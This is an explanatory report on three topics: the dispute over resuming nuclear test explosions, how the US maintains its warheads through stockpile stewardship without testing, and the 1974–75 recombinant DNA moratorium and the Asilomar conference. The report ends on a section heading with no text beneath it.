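When Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023, it said it wanted the same status as the United States, which had signed but not ratified. It also said it would not test unless the United States tested first. The US State Department had already been reporting for several years that some Russian activities broke the zero-yield standard, and had raised similar concerns about China.

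On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had ordered US tests "on an equal basis". He did not say what kind. Three days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the government was talking about "noncritical explosions", which test the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion. Other officials suggested the United States would match whatever Russia and China were doing. President Vladimir Putin replied that Russia would take reciprocal measures if the United States tested, and asked officials to consider whether to begin preparations.

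The administration gave its most specific evidence in February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, said that China had carried out nuclear tests, including one at its Lop Nur site on 22 June 2020. His colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event that day, and that the data did not fit an earthquake or mining blast. He later estimated the yield at ten tons, or more if China had muffled the explosion. The method in a 2012 National Research Council study gives about 20 tons for the same signal.

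Robert Floyd, head of the organisation that runs the monitoring system, responded on the day Yeaw described the signal. He said the system had detected two very small events, far below the level at which it could identify a nuclear test, and that nobody could confidently determine their cause from those data alone. Outsiders therefore cannot confirm the accusation, but Floyd's statement does not refute it, because the US government may have other intelligence. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that China and Russia both deny testing.

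The technical importance of the alleged tests depends on their yield. The 2012 study found that tests of between one and 100 tons could help any of the three countries check its computer models, modernise its arsenal and develop low-yield weapons. Designing a strategic weapon outside a country's past experience would probably require several much larger tests, which the monitoring system would be much more likely to identify. So the moratorium probably prevents the most significant advances even if the US accusation is true.

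On 30 September 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the warheads, set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve detection of muffled nuclear tests. Researchers measured the blast with seismometers, low-frequency sound detectors, electromagnetic sensors and instruments that sampled tracer chemicals. They planned to use the data to check and refine the models used to interpret suspicious signals. In its announcement, NNSA (2026) treated the Chinese test as an established fact and said it had been muffled.

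By early December 2026, no country was known to have resumed explosive testing. The last test a government openly acknowledged was North Korea's in September 2017. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy in Vienna, said in mid-November that tests might resume somewhere and that Russia would respond, according to Moskva 24's *Постпред РФ Ульянов допустил возобновление ядерных испытаний в мире* (2026).

### Self-interest or a binding norm

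One explanation for why the halt has lasted is that it benefits the United States, the country best able to end it. The United States conducted 1,030 tests before it stopped, compared with Russia's 715 and China's 45, so it has the most data for checking its computer models. Goodman and Mallin argue that it has the least to gain and the most to lose if all countries resume testing. China would learn much more from a new test than the United States would.

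American self-interest does not explain why China stopped testing. China was far behind in 1996 and had good technical reasons to continue. India and Pakistan are even harder to explain this way. The Security Council and the established nuclear powers condemned their 1998 tests, and both countries soon announced moratoria that they have kept since. Supporters of the treaty see these cases as evidence of a norm, a shared expectation that discourages testing even by governments that never accepted a legal ban. Any such norm has limits, since North Korea tested six times despite condemnation and sanctions.

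For Russia, reciprocity fits the evidence better than either explanation. Moscow has publicly tied its restraint to what the United States does. Clinton set a similar condition in 1993, but he did not carry out his threat when China tested, largely because he wanted a test-ban treaty and the extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The norm against testing seems to have influenced the American decision when the halt was weakest. Since then, self-interest has probably been enough to keep the United States from testing, as long as its laboratories could keep the old warheads working.

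Too little time has passed since Trump's order to settle the argument. Cortright estimated that preparing the Nevada site could take 18 months or more, so the lack of a US test by December 2026 might be due to restraint, a lack of preparation or Wright's narrower reading of the order.

The case for resuming tests rests on suspicion of other countries, which more openness might ease but better upkeep cannot. In 2023 the United States offered to explore letting countries bring radiation detectors to each other's permitted experiments to check that no chain reaction took place. In October 2026 CNA's *US and China discuss reciprocal visits to nuclear sites* (2026) reported that China had raised the idea of mutual visits to nuclear laboratories. The United States was also willing to discuss visits to test sites, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik's *媒体：中美初步讨论互访核设施* (2026), though China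 still refused any talks that might limit the growth of its arsenal.

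## How the United States keeps nuclear weapons in service without test explosions

All US nuclear warheads in service descend from designs of the 1970s and 1980s. Their makers planned for them to last 20 years, according to *Nuclear Weapons*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on the arsenal, and some now contain parts more than 40 years old. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) keeps them working through stockpile stewardship, a programme of inspection, simulation, small experiments and refurbishment that the government set up in 1993 to replace test explosions.

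### What ages inside a warhead

Weapon designers call the primary's plutonium core the pit. The second stage, or secondary, supplies most of the yield of a large weapon, but it fails completely if the primary releases too little energy, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report*. Most of the worry about ageing therefore concerns the primary.

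Only about one plutonium atom in 700 decays in 50 years, and the damage to the surrounding metal matters more than the loss of plutonium. Each decaying atom shoots out a helium nucleus and recoils, which knocks neighbouring atoms out of place, and the helium stays trapped in the metal. Many of the displaced atoms drift back, which partly repairs the damage.

Other parts age faster. High explosive and plastics break down chemically, and uranium and plutonium parts can corrode, according to NNSA's *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006). About 5 per cent of the tritium that boosts the primary decays every year. Air force and navy technicians replace the tritium containers on a schedule, along with the batteries and the neutron generators, which help start the chain reaction. New tritium comes from two commercial power reactors. The United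 States therefore needs a supply of new parts and materials to keep its weapons in service without nuclear tests.

### Taking a warhead apart

Every year NNSA picks some weapons of each type at random for inspection. Suppose it picks a W78, a warhead that has been used on Minuteman missiles since around 1979. An Air Force crew replaces it with a spare, and a guarded truck takes the W78 to the Pantex Plant near Amarillo, Texas, where technicians dismantle it.

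According to *Weapons surveillance* (Coggeshall, 2021), engineers first use methods that leave the parts usable, such as visual inspection and imaging of the interior, and then choose a few weapons for tests that destroy the parts. The site that made a component usually does its destructive testing, so Los Alamos examines pits and detonators. Other weapons go through flight tests, for which technicians replace the nuclear package with instruments that transmit data (NNSA, 2022). If inspectors have not destroyed the W78's parts, Pantex may reassemble the warhead and return it to storage as a reserve.

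Inspectors examine only a small sample of weapons each year. When the stockpile had nine types of weapon, Sandia Lab News reported that they took 11 of each type a year, about 100 in all. The laboratories say this gives them a 90 per cent chance of finding, within two years, any defect that affects a tenth of the weapons of a given type. If one weapon in ten has the defect, the chance that all 22 weapons sampled in two years are sound is 0.9²², or about 10 per cent. If the defect affects only one weapon in a hundred, the chance of finding it in two years falls to about 20 per cent. Sampling is therefore much less likely to catch a fault that has only begun to spread than one that runs through a whole design.

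For that reason, NNSA also has a programme to predict how parts will age. In 2007 it planned to expand this work, partly because it had a backlog of inspections. *Nuclear Weapons* (2016), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that NNSA instead cut the programme's funding by more than half by 2015 and later dropped planned studies of how non-nuclear parts age. The directors of all three weapons laboratories were concerned about the cuts. The halt on testing had made such predictions more important, but the programme still had to compete for money with the agency's other work.

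### Checking calculations against old explosions

If inspectors find a crack or a chemical change in a W78 warhead, designers have to decide whether it matters. Before 1992 they could settle a hard case with a nuclear test. Now they use computer programs that simulate the detonation of the high explosive, the compression of the pit, the chain reaction, the fusion of the boost gas and the flow of energy to the secondary.

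Designers check their simulation programs against the records of past tests. They simulate a device that the United States exploded and compare the result with the yield and other measurements recorded at the time. *The Chapter on US Nuclear Testing Must be Closed* (Smith, 2024) counts 1,054 US tests, including 24 held jointly with Britain. Russia and China ran fewer tests and recorded less data in each, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Introducing Certification of Technical Necessity for Resumption of Nuclear Explosive Testing*.

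A computer simulation's agreement with old tests is good evidence about weapons that closely resemble the ones tested, but weaker evidence about a weapon that has changed. Older programs contained adjustable factors that designers tuned until the calculation matched the test. This tuning can hide a gap in the physics that may not matter until someone alters a material or a dimension. Much of the experimental work in stockpile stewardship aims to replace tuned factors with measured properties.

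To decide whether a weapon will still work, the laboratories compare its margin with the uncertainty in their calculations. The margin is the difference between a part's expected performance and the minimum required. In a hypothetical case, a secondary needs at least 5 kilotons from its primary, and designers calculate that the primary will deliver 7, so the margin is 2 kilotons. If the errors in those figures could add up to 1 kiloton, the margin is twice the uncertainty, and the designers can be fairly confident. If ageing then cuts the expected output to 6 kilotons, and ignorance about old plutonium raises the uncertainty to 1.5, the margin falls to about 0.7 times the uncertainty, and the weapon might fail.

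The laboratories can respond by increasing the margin, for example by changing the boost gas, or by doing experiments to reduce the uncertainty. The method depends on the experts having thought of everything that could go wrong. Los Alamos was confident in the W52 in 1962, but its estimate of its own error was wrong.

### Experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion

Experimenters at Los Alamos detonate full-size mock primaries in which another heavy metal replaces the plutonium, and take X-ray pictures as the metal implodes. If the pictures differ from the predictions of the designers' implosion model, the designers know the model has an error.

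A substitute metal does not behave exactly like plutonium, so other experiments use plutonium itself. JASPER, a gas gun in Nevada, fires projectiles at small plutonium targets to measure how the metal responds to a strong shock. Its operators completed 193 shots in its first 20 years, according to NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024). In tunnels at the same site, researchers also set off high explosive next to plutonium in arrangements that cannot sustain a chain reaction. These subcritical experiments comply with the zero-yield standard.

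The laboratories still lack good X-ray pictures of plutonium late in an implosion. Scorpius, a new accelerator in the Nevada tunnels, should supply them, but it is behind schedule.

The best-known facility is the National Ignition Facility at Livermore. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, producing X-rays that crush a pellet of deuterium and tritium. On 5 December 2022 the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules of energy to the target and fusion released 3.15 megajoules, the first time a laboratory fusion experiment had released more energy than the lasers delivered. The lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, so the experiment was still far from generating net power. Later shots have released more fusion energy.

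The fusion reactions that day released about as much energy as three-quarters of a kilogram of TNT. The experiment helps stewardship because weapon designers can study burning fusion fuel directly and check whether their computer programs predict its behavior, but they cannot learn from it whether a particular W78 would work.

All of this feeds the simulations, which run on some of the world's fastest computers. The newest, El Capitan at Livermore, can do more than a billion billion calculations a second.

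### Replacing parts and reporting to the president

NNSA replaces parts that wear out or prove faulty. In larger jobs, called life extension programmes, technicians keep the nuclear components and renew much of the rest. The first W76 submarine warhead to complete such a programme returned to service in 2008, 30 years after the type entered the stockpile. According to an NNSA fact sheet, the agency classes work on a weapon as a modification if it changes the weapon's military capabilities and as an alteration if it doesn't.

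The laboratories report on every type of weapon once a year. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how Los Alamos does this. Staff at Los Alamos and Sandia write a joint report on the W78, which includes whether the warhead needs a nuclear test. They compile results from the year's inspections, flight tests and simulations rather than doing new experiments or calculations for the report, and they list any faults still under investigation.

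A "red team" from all three laboratories then looks for mistakes in the assessment, and a separate Livermore team makes its own assessment of the W78's nuclear performance. By 30 September the director of Los Alamos signs a letter to the secretaries of energy and defence. The law requires the director to state whether any problem needs a nuclear test, which tests might be useful even if they are not necessary, and whether the laboratory's tools are good enough. The commander of the nuclear forces writes a separate letter after taking advice from a group that includes retired weapons experts.

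The two secretaries must send the letters unaltered to the president, who passes them to Congress by 15 March. The cycle takes about 14 months, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), so each one begins before the previous one ends. Officials told GAO that they would inform the president and Congress at once if a weapon developed a fault that only a test could resolve.

Nearly all the reviewers work, or used to work, for the three laboratories. Livermore and Los Alamos have been rivals since the 1950s, which gives each a reason to find the other's errors. But because they use the same methods and old test data, an error common to both could survive every stage of the review.

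### How long plutonium lasts

The laboratories' most important claim about ageing is about the pits, because the United States lost the ability to make them in quantity when its Rocky Flats factory in Colorado closed in 1989. In 2006 Los Alamos and Livermore concluded that most pits would last at least 85 years. They had tested metal from pits between 15 and 44 years old. They had also tested plutonium artificially aged to the equivalent of 65 years, and found no significant change in density or strength.

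JASON, an independent panel of scientists that advises the government, reviewed this work and was more optimistic. It judged that the plutonium in most types of primary would stay usable for more than 100 years, and that the problems with the others had clear remedies. According to a 2007 newsletter from the American Physical Society, this conclusion put in doubt the need for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that the government wanted partly because it doubted that the old weapons would last. Congress later refused to fund the new warhead.

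JASON was less reassuring in a November 2019 letter, which NNSA (2020) passed on to the Senate. The panel saw no impending problem, but it complained that the laboratories had not given plutonium ageing enough priority since 2006, and warned that their programs might not be valid for old pits. It also urged NNSA to restart pit production quickly, because building the factories would take so long that some pits would reach 80 years old even if all went well.

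JASON's latest study, *Plutonium Aging* (2026), is the most detailed since 2006. Researchers began to see some effects of ageing after 2010, and newer experiments comparing fresh and old plutonium confirm that its properties change gradually. These changes do not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance. NNSA has released only a summary of the study, which does not repeat the 100-year estimate or offer a new one. The summary defines a pit's lifetime as the age at which the weapon has lost too much margin, so lifetimes differ from one weapon to another. The laboratories expect to have updated assessments by 2030.

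These findings matter because Congress has told NNSA to develop the capacity to make 80 pits a year, at Los Alamos and at a new plant in South Carolina. Los Alamos made 31 between 2007 and 2011, and the new plant may not be finished before the 2030s. Liang (2026) reports in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* that NNSA provisionally estimates the cost of that plant alone at $25 billion. In *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, Spaulding and Asplund (2026) accuse the agency of cutting corners on safety to solve a problem that leading scientists say does not exist.

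That goes a little further than JASON did. The panel found measurable ageing and recommended that NNSA establish pit production in case it needs the option later, though its findings do support a slower pace. The strongest reason to move quickly is probably that NNSA wants to build new warheads, some of which need new pits no matter how well the old ones last.

### What the programme costs

NNSA's budget for "weapons activities" was $20.4 billion in fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). A separate law added $3.9 billion, most of which NNSA expected to commit in the same year. NNSA requested $27.4 billion for fiscal year 2027.

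These figures cover much more than a substitute for testing. The regular 2026 budget included:

- $5.9 billion to maintain, modernise and dismantle warheads
- $5.3 billion to rebuild the factories that make parts and materials
- $3.3 billion for research, simulation, experiments and certification
- $3.3 billion to run and repair the sites
- $2.5 billion for security, transport, computer systems and smaller items

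The budget excludes missiles, submarines and bombers, which the Defense Department pays for separately. Research that most directly replaces testing takes about a sixth of the budget, although it also relies on the sites and their staff. The United States did not stop testing to save money. In 2003 Sandia estimated that one underground test would cost about $140 million in today's dollars, so the money spent on this research would pay for more than 20 tests a year.

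Nearly half of the funding increase NNSA requested for 2027 was for factories. Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2026) pointed out that the request had no separate line for nuclear testing.

Money does not fully solve the problem of retaining skilled staff. NNSA's laboratories and plants employ about 60,000 people, but new staff take a long time to qualify, and the agency admits that lost experience is hard to replace. Someone who was 30 at the last US test in 1992 is now 64, so the loss of test experience that Miller and his colleagues feared in 1987 is close.

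### What improved without a test

The United States has not produced a new type of warhead since the 1980s. The arsenal's capability can still change, because what a weapon can destroy also depends on where and when it explodes.

The W76-1, the refurbished version of the most numerous submarine warhead, received a new fuze, the device that triggers detonation. The old fuze set off the warhead at a height fixed before launch. Because the warhead falls along a slanting path, one that was going to overshoot a strongly protected target, such as a missile silo, would explode too far beyond the target to destroy it. The new fuze can adjust the height during flight, so it can set off an overshooting warhead earlier, while it is still high above the silo but close enough to destroy it. Physics Today describes this as a way to compensate for what would otherwise be near misses.

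*How US nuclear force modernization is undermining strategic stability* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Postol, 2017) estimated that such fuzes had roughly tripled the overall killing power of US ballistic missiles. The government had publicly presented the work as a matter of safety and reliability. The estimate could be well off because it depends on assumptions about the missiles' accuracy and the strength of Russian silos, both of which are secret, but the increase itself is much harder to dispute. At the time, about 500 of the 890 warheads on US submarines were W76s.

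Accuracy can also substitute for yield. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb that lands half as far from a hardened target needs only about an eighth of the yield to destroy it. The B61-12 bomb, which uses this relationship, has a guided tail and a maximum yield that outside analysts put at 50 kilotons. One of the bombs it was meant to replace, the B61-7, was unguided and had a maximum yield of about 360 kilotons. By the cube-root rule, the B61-12 is as effective as the B61-7 against a hardened target if it lands about half as far away.

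The Pentagon wanted a submarine warhead with a much smaller yield, so that it could answer a limited Russian nuclear attack without using a 100-kiloton weapon. NNSA altered some existing W76s to make one, the W76-2, which the navy deployed around the end of 2019. Outside analysts estimate its yield at about 5 kilotons and generally believe that only the primary explodes. If so, the United States gained a new military option by using only part of a design it had already tested.

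| Weapon | Nuclear design | Main change | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W76-1 | Existing W76 | Fuze that adjusts the height of the explosion | In service |
| W76-2 | Existing W76, altered | Much lower yield | In service |
| B61-12 | Existing B61, with reused nuclear parts | Guided tail | Production finished |
| B61-13 | Existing B61 | Guided tail, with a higher yield than the B61-12 | In production |
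| W87-1 | Based on the existing W87, with newly made pits | Replacement for the W78 | In development |
| W93 | New warhead, based on tested designs | New re-entry body for submarine missiles | Early development |

The W93 comes closest to a new nuclear design. NNSA wants it to give the navy a more survivable weapon, and planned to begin its engineering development in the 2027 financial year, according to the Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities*. The agency has said that the W93 will not need a nuclear test because its main nuclear components will be based on designs that are already deployed or have been tested. The laboratories will mostly judge for themselves how far the components can depart from those designs.

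The halt in test explosions has so far prevented, or at least discouraged, the United States from fielding a weapon whose nuclear parts work in a new way. It has done little to limit changes to fuzes, guidance and the choice of yields, which did not require test explosions. Much of the arsenal's capability could therefore keep growing while the warheads' nuclear designs stayed the same.

### Whether small changes add up

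Some critics think that stewardship cannot keep old weapons reliable for ever. Each refurbishment slightly changes a weapon's materials, dimensions and manufacturing methods. Any one change may be harmless, but after several refurbishments the weapon in service no longer quite matches the one the United States tested. Paul Robinson, a former head of Sandia, told Congress in 2008 that nobody could guarantee the weapons' reliability without testing them. Senator Jon Kyl, who had organised the Senate's rejection of the test ban treaty, cited Robinson the following year in an article calling for new tests.

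Lewis (2009), in *Jon Kyl Arizona Test Site*, answered that Robinson had already opposed the treaty in 1999 and that almost everyone else had become less worried since then. That is a fair point about the balance of expert opinion, but it does not address the argument about accumulating changes. JASON took that argument seriously in its 2019 letter, warning that modifying the high explosive or making certain other changes to increase a weapon's margin could make the weapon differ from the versions whose tests support its certification.

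NNSA's own plans give the critics some support. It has abandoned some of the old manufacturing methods because they were dangerous, and it has not used others for more than 30 years. Its new uranium plant in Tennessee will cast parts in microwave furnaces, which the original makers did not use, so even a part with exactly the right shape may have slightly different impurities or a different internal structure. NNSA has set up a team that includes weapon designers from Livermore and Los Alamos to check the cast parts, and has planned further tests of how the parts age and whether they react with other materials.

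The laboratories reply that they can refuse proposed changes. They can keep the original material, as in the refurbishment of the W88, where NNSA is installing fresh high explosive without changing the warhead's nuclear design. They can also measure a new part, simulate its effect and reject it if the margin becomes too small. JASON examined the refurbishment programmes in 2009 and found no evidence that accumulated changes had made it riskier to certify the warheads. Smith argues that further nuclear tests would add only a little to what three decades of laboratory work have already shown.

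The evidence so far supports the laboratories more than their critics on the weapons that have been refurbished. The laboratories have found and dealt with faults for more than 30 years without asking for a test. But only a test could prove them wrong about a weapon's full performance, so the lack of known failures is weaker evidence than it would be for a machine that people use every day. The critics' argument will be stronger for the W87-1 and the W93, which will contain more newly made parts than any refurbished warhead.

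### Whether stewardship sustains an arms race

Other critics worry instead that the programme works too well. They argue that the laboratories kept the staff, money and tools to go on improving weapons after testing stopped, and that rival governments respond to those improvements. The strongest example is again the W76-1 fuze. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Warhead “Super-Fuze” Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force*, Kristensen argued that other countries would increasingly see US missile submarines as first-strike weapons and plan for the worst. A Russian commander who believes that US warheads could destroy most silos in one attack has a reason to launch early after a warning, even if the warning is false.

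The Obama administration promised in 2010 that life extension would not provide new military capabilities. The argument that the fuze kept this promise, because it only helped an old warhead do its existing job better, would not reassure people within the weapon's range.

Defence officials say that the United States is responding to others. The Pentagon's handbook correctly says that the country reduced its arsenal while Russia and China added new kinds of nuclear weapon. Russia and China had their own reasons, so the US programme does not explain everything they built, though it probably made restraint harder to defend in both countries.

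Officials have also become more open about wanting new weapons. Williams (2026), the head of NNSA, told Congress in April that the agency would no longer be defined solely by scientific stewardship and would focus on producing weapons. The agency had completed the first B61-13 almost a year early, and in 2026 it was running seven warhead programmes at once. That summer, a House committee approved a bill that would require the capacity to make at least 180 pits a year by 2050, and a Senate committee approved one that would authorise up to two new or modified nuclear weapons.

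## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–1975

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They had no power to enforce the request. The moratorium lasted seven months, until scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to let most of the experiments go ahead under safety rules.

The conference in February 1975 ended the moratorium. Writers sometimes credit it with starting the moratorium, because it became much more famous than the request for one. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), an otherwise careful history, makes this mistake in one sentence.

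### Berg's tumour virus experiment

To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts DNA from two sources with enzymes and joins the pieces in a test tube. One piece is often a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own. The biologist puts the joined molecule into a bacterium, which copies the foreign DNA each time it divides. The bacterium may also make the product the foreign gene codes for, such as a hormone. The usual host was a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli* called K12. Other strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut.

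Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, studied SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in newborn laboratory animals and can turn human cells malignant in a culture dish. In December 1970 his graduate student Janet Mertz began preparing to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, so that the bacteria would produce copies to study. She described the plan the next summer on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might get into people and spread. Berg saw no real danger at first, but he had called off the experiment by early 1972. Mertz made some of the recombinant DNA that June and destroyed it without putting it into bacteria.

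Pollack's worry about laboratory habits was reasonable. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) reports that many of the scientists entering the field had trained as biochemists and knew little about handling germs. When Berg had his own staff tested, all of them had antibodies to SV40, showing that they had been exposed to the virus, though none had become ill.

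Berg's decision bound only his own laboratory, and the technique was getting easier. Mertz and a colleague found that one enzyme, EcoRI, cut DNA so that the ends stuck together by themselves. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used EcoRI to join two plasmids and grow the result in *E. coli*. They then did the same with frog DNA, working with another of Berg's students, John Morrow. Yi argues that Berg's retreat from tumour viruses had left an opening for researchers who worked with other kinds of DNA, a small-scale example of displacement.

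Other scientists began asking for the new plasmids. Some planned the tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Researchers at a conference in June 1973 had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

### What the letter asked scientists to stop

The committee's letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. Cohen and Boyer signed it, as did James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two classes of experiment:

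- **Type 1:** building plasmids that might give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. This included new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
- **Type 2:** joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to any other DNA that copies itself.

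"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules", the 1974 letter that called for the moratorium, treated animal DNA more leniently. It advised scientists to weigh carefully any plan to join animal DNA to DNA from a plasmid or a bacterial virus, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. This advice would have covered the earlier experiment that joined frog DNA to a bacterial plasmid, so a scientist could have repeated that experiment during the moratorium without breaking its terms.

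The signatories admitted they were acting on possible risks and had little experimental evidence of real ones. They wanted the halt to last until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to stop the new molecules spreading. They also asked for an international meeting early the following year and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. Watson had suggested the meeting partly to keep the delay short, according to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

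### What carried on

The moratorium left the rest of molecular biology and some recombinant DNA work unaffected. The letter did not mention plant DNA, and it left scientists free to join DNA from harmless bacteria. Some laboratories may have stopped more work than the signatories asked. Distillations describes research around the world as officially or unofficially on hold until the conference. David Baltimore, a virologist who had signed the letter, set aside his plan to study polio with recombinant DNA.

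The moratorium is a doubtful example of continued use. The signatories agreed not to start experiments of the two types, so laboratories could keep the plasmids and bacteria they had already made, but these were research materials. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reports that the new techniques had so far had "no practical application". No patient took a recombinant drug and no company sold one, so the moratorium offers almost no evidence about how a freeze affects the upkeep of existing systems or the people who use them.

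Work on commercial uses also continued. In May 1974 the New York Times reported that bacteria carrying animal genes might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed Stanford's patents, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent on the basic method. Cohen filed the internal paperwork on 24 June, a month before the letter came out, and Stanford applied for the patent in November, during the moratorium. The application didn't violate the letter, which covered experiments, but some of Berg's colleagues worried about how it would look for Stanford to seek a patent on a technique while its scientists advised everyone else to go slowly with it.

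### Four days at Asilomar

The Asilomar conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 invited participants, including 51 from institutions outside the United States and 21 from the press.

The participants at Asilomar disagreed about how dangerous the work was and had little data to settle it. Watson, who by then regretted signing the letter, wanted the moratorium lifted with or without guidelines. On the last evening, several lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable if an accident hurt someone. Berg later said the lawyers had put the fear of God into the audience. The organisers stayed up that night to write a statement, and the next morning the participants voted on its parts by show of hands. Nearly everyone accepted the main recommendation, which was to resume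 most of the work with suitable precautions. According to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), Watson, Cohen and the Stanford geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the document.

The participants kept a narrower halt in place, advising against cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous germs, and against growing more than ten litres of any recombinant culture that could make a harmful product. For other experiments, they wanted precautions to match the estimated risk. Since nobody could estimate the risks well, they proposed to start with strict rules and relax them as knowledge improved.

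Much of their agreement rested on an idea scientists worked out in unscheduled workshops during the meeting. Besides building better laboratories, they could breed bacteria that would die outside the lab.

### The NIH guidelines

NIH turned these principles into detailed guidelines, which it issued on 23 June 1976. Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped organise the conference, described them in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977).

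Each permitted experiment needed two kinds of barrier. The first, physical containment, had four levels. P1 required ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory, and P2 added precautions such as limits on procedures that throw droplets into the air. A P3 laboratory had lower air pressure than the rest of the building, so that air flowed in when someone opened a door. P4 required a sealed facility with airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out.

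Biological containment had three levels for work in *E. coli*. EK1 used the ordinary K12 strain, which rarely settles in the gut, and plasmids or viruses that do not easily move to other bacteria. For EK2, scientists had to disable the bacteria, the plasmid or both, so that the foreign DNA had no more than one chance in 100 million of surviving outside special laboratory conditions. They could do this with mutations that made the bacteria depend on unusual nutrients or die on contact with bile. EK3 bacteria met the same standard and had also passed tests in animals.

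Suppose a biologist with an NIH grant wanted to find the gene for a protein in chicken eggs. The simplest method was to cut up all of a chicken's DNA, put the mixed fragments into bacteria and search the colonies for the one with the gene. Nobody would know what most of the fragments did, and some might come from a dormant virus. The guidelines therefore required P3 and EK2 containment. The biologist would describe the hazards and precautions in the grant application, the university would certify that it had the right facilities, and NIH's scientific reviewers would check both.

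After finding the right colony and showing that it contained no harmful genes, the biologist could move the work down to P2 and EK1. The biologist could also purify the egg gene first. If it made up at least 99 per cent of the DNA and there was evidence that it was harmless, one of the two barriers could be a step lower from the start. With monkey DNA instead of chicken DNA, the experiment would have needed either P3 with EK3 or P4 with EK2. NIH had not certified any EK3 bacteria by January 1977, so only a scientist with access to one of the few P4 laboratories could have done the experiment.

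These rules would also have allowed the experiment that Berg gave up in 1972. The National Cancer Institute rated SV40 a low-risk tumour virus, and the guidelines allowed DNA from such viruses in EK2 bacteria in a P4 laboratory.

| Experiment in bacteria | Berg letter, July 1974 | Asilomar, February 1975 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding DNA from a tumour virus | Defer | Allowed with disabled bacteria and moderate physical containment | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3; banned for viruses rated moderate risk |
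| Adding mixed DNA from a bird | Weigh carefully | Allowed with disabled bacteria and moderate physical containment | P3 with EK2 |
| Adding new antibiotic resistance | Defer | Allowed in human germs with moderate or high containment | Banned if it could make a drug less useful |
| Adding a gene for a potent toxin | Defer | Defer | Banned |

When NIH (1976) released the guidelines, it noted that they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. They also banned the release of any recombinant organism into the environment. NIH's advisers could grant exemptions only for cultures of more than ten litres that promised a direct benefit to society.

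At first the guidelines bound only scientists employed or funded by NIH (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Several other federal agencies soon applied them to their own grants, but companies could choose whether to comply. Britain wrote its own rules, which banned no experiment outright. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that the European Molecular Biology Organization, a scientific society, helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic.

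### Why NIH relaxed the rules

NIH eased the guidelines at the end of 1978, especially for work in *E. coli*. In January 1980, by which time it was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects, it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of containment. It relaxed the rules again in 1981, and by 2015 they placed few constraints on this research.

The main reason was that nothing had gone wrong. In February 1978 Berg drafted a new letter, which he never published, saying that more than 250 studies had shown no sign of harm to people or the environment. On its own this was fairly weak evidence, because 250 studies without an accident are compatible with an accident rate of one in a hundred, and because scientists had done much of the work behind the barriers whose need was in question.

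In 1977, biologists discovered that the genes of animals and other higher organisms contain long stretches, called introns, that the cell has to remove before it can use the gene's instructions. Bacteria lack the machinery to remove them, so a random piece of animal DNA was much less likely to make a bacterium dangerous than people had feared in 1974.

Politics could have led to stricter limits on recombinant DNA research. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), imposed a three-month moratorium of its own, then wrote the NIH guidelines into local law. By 1978 members of Congress had introduced 16 bills to regulate the research. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none passed.

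### Whether scientists kept to the moratorium, and why

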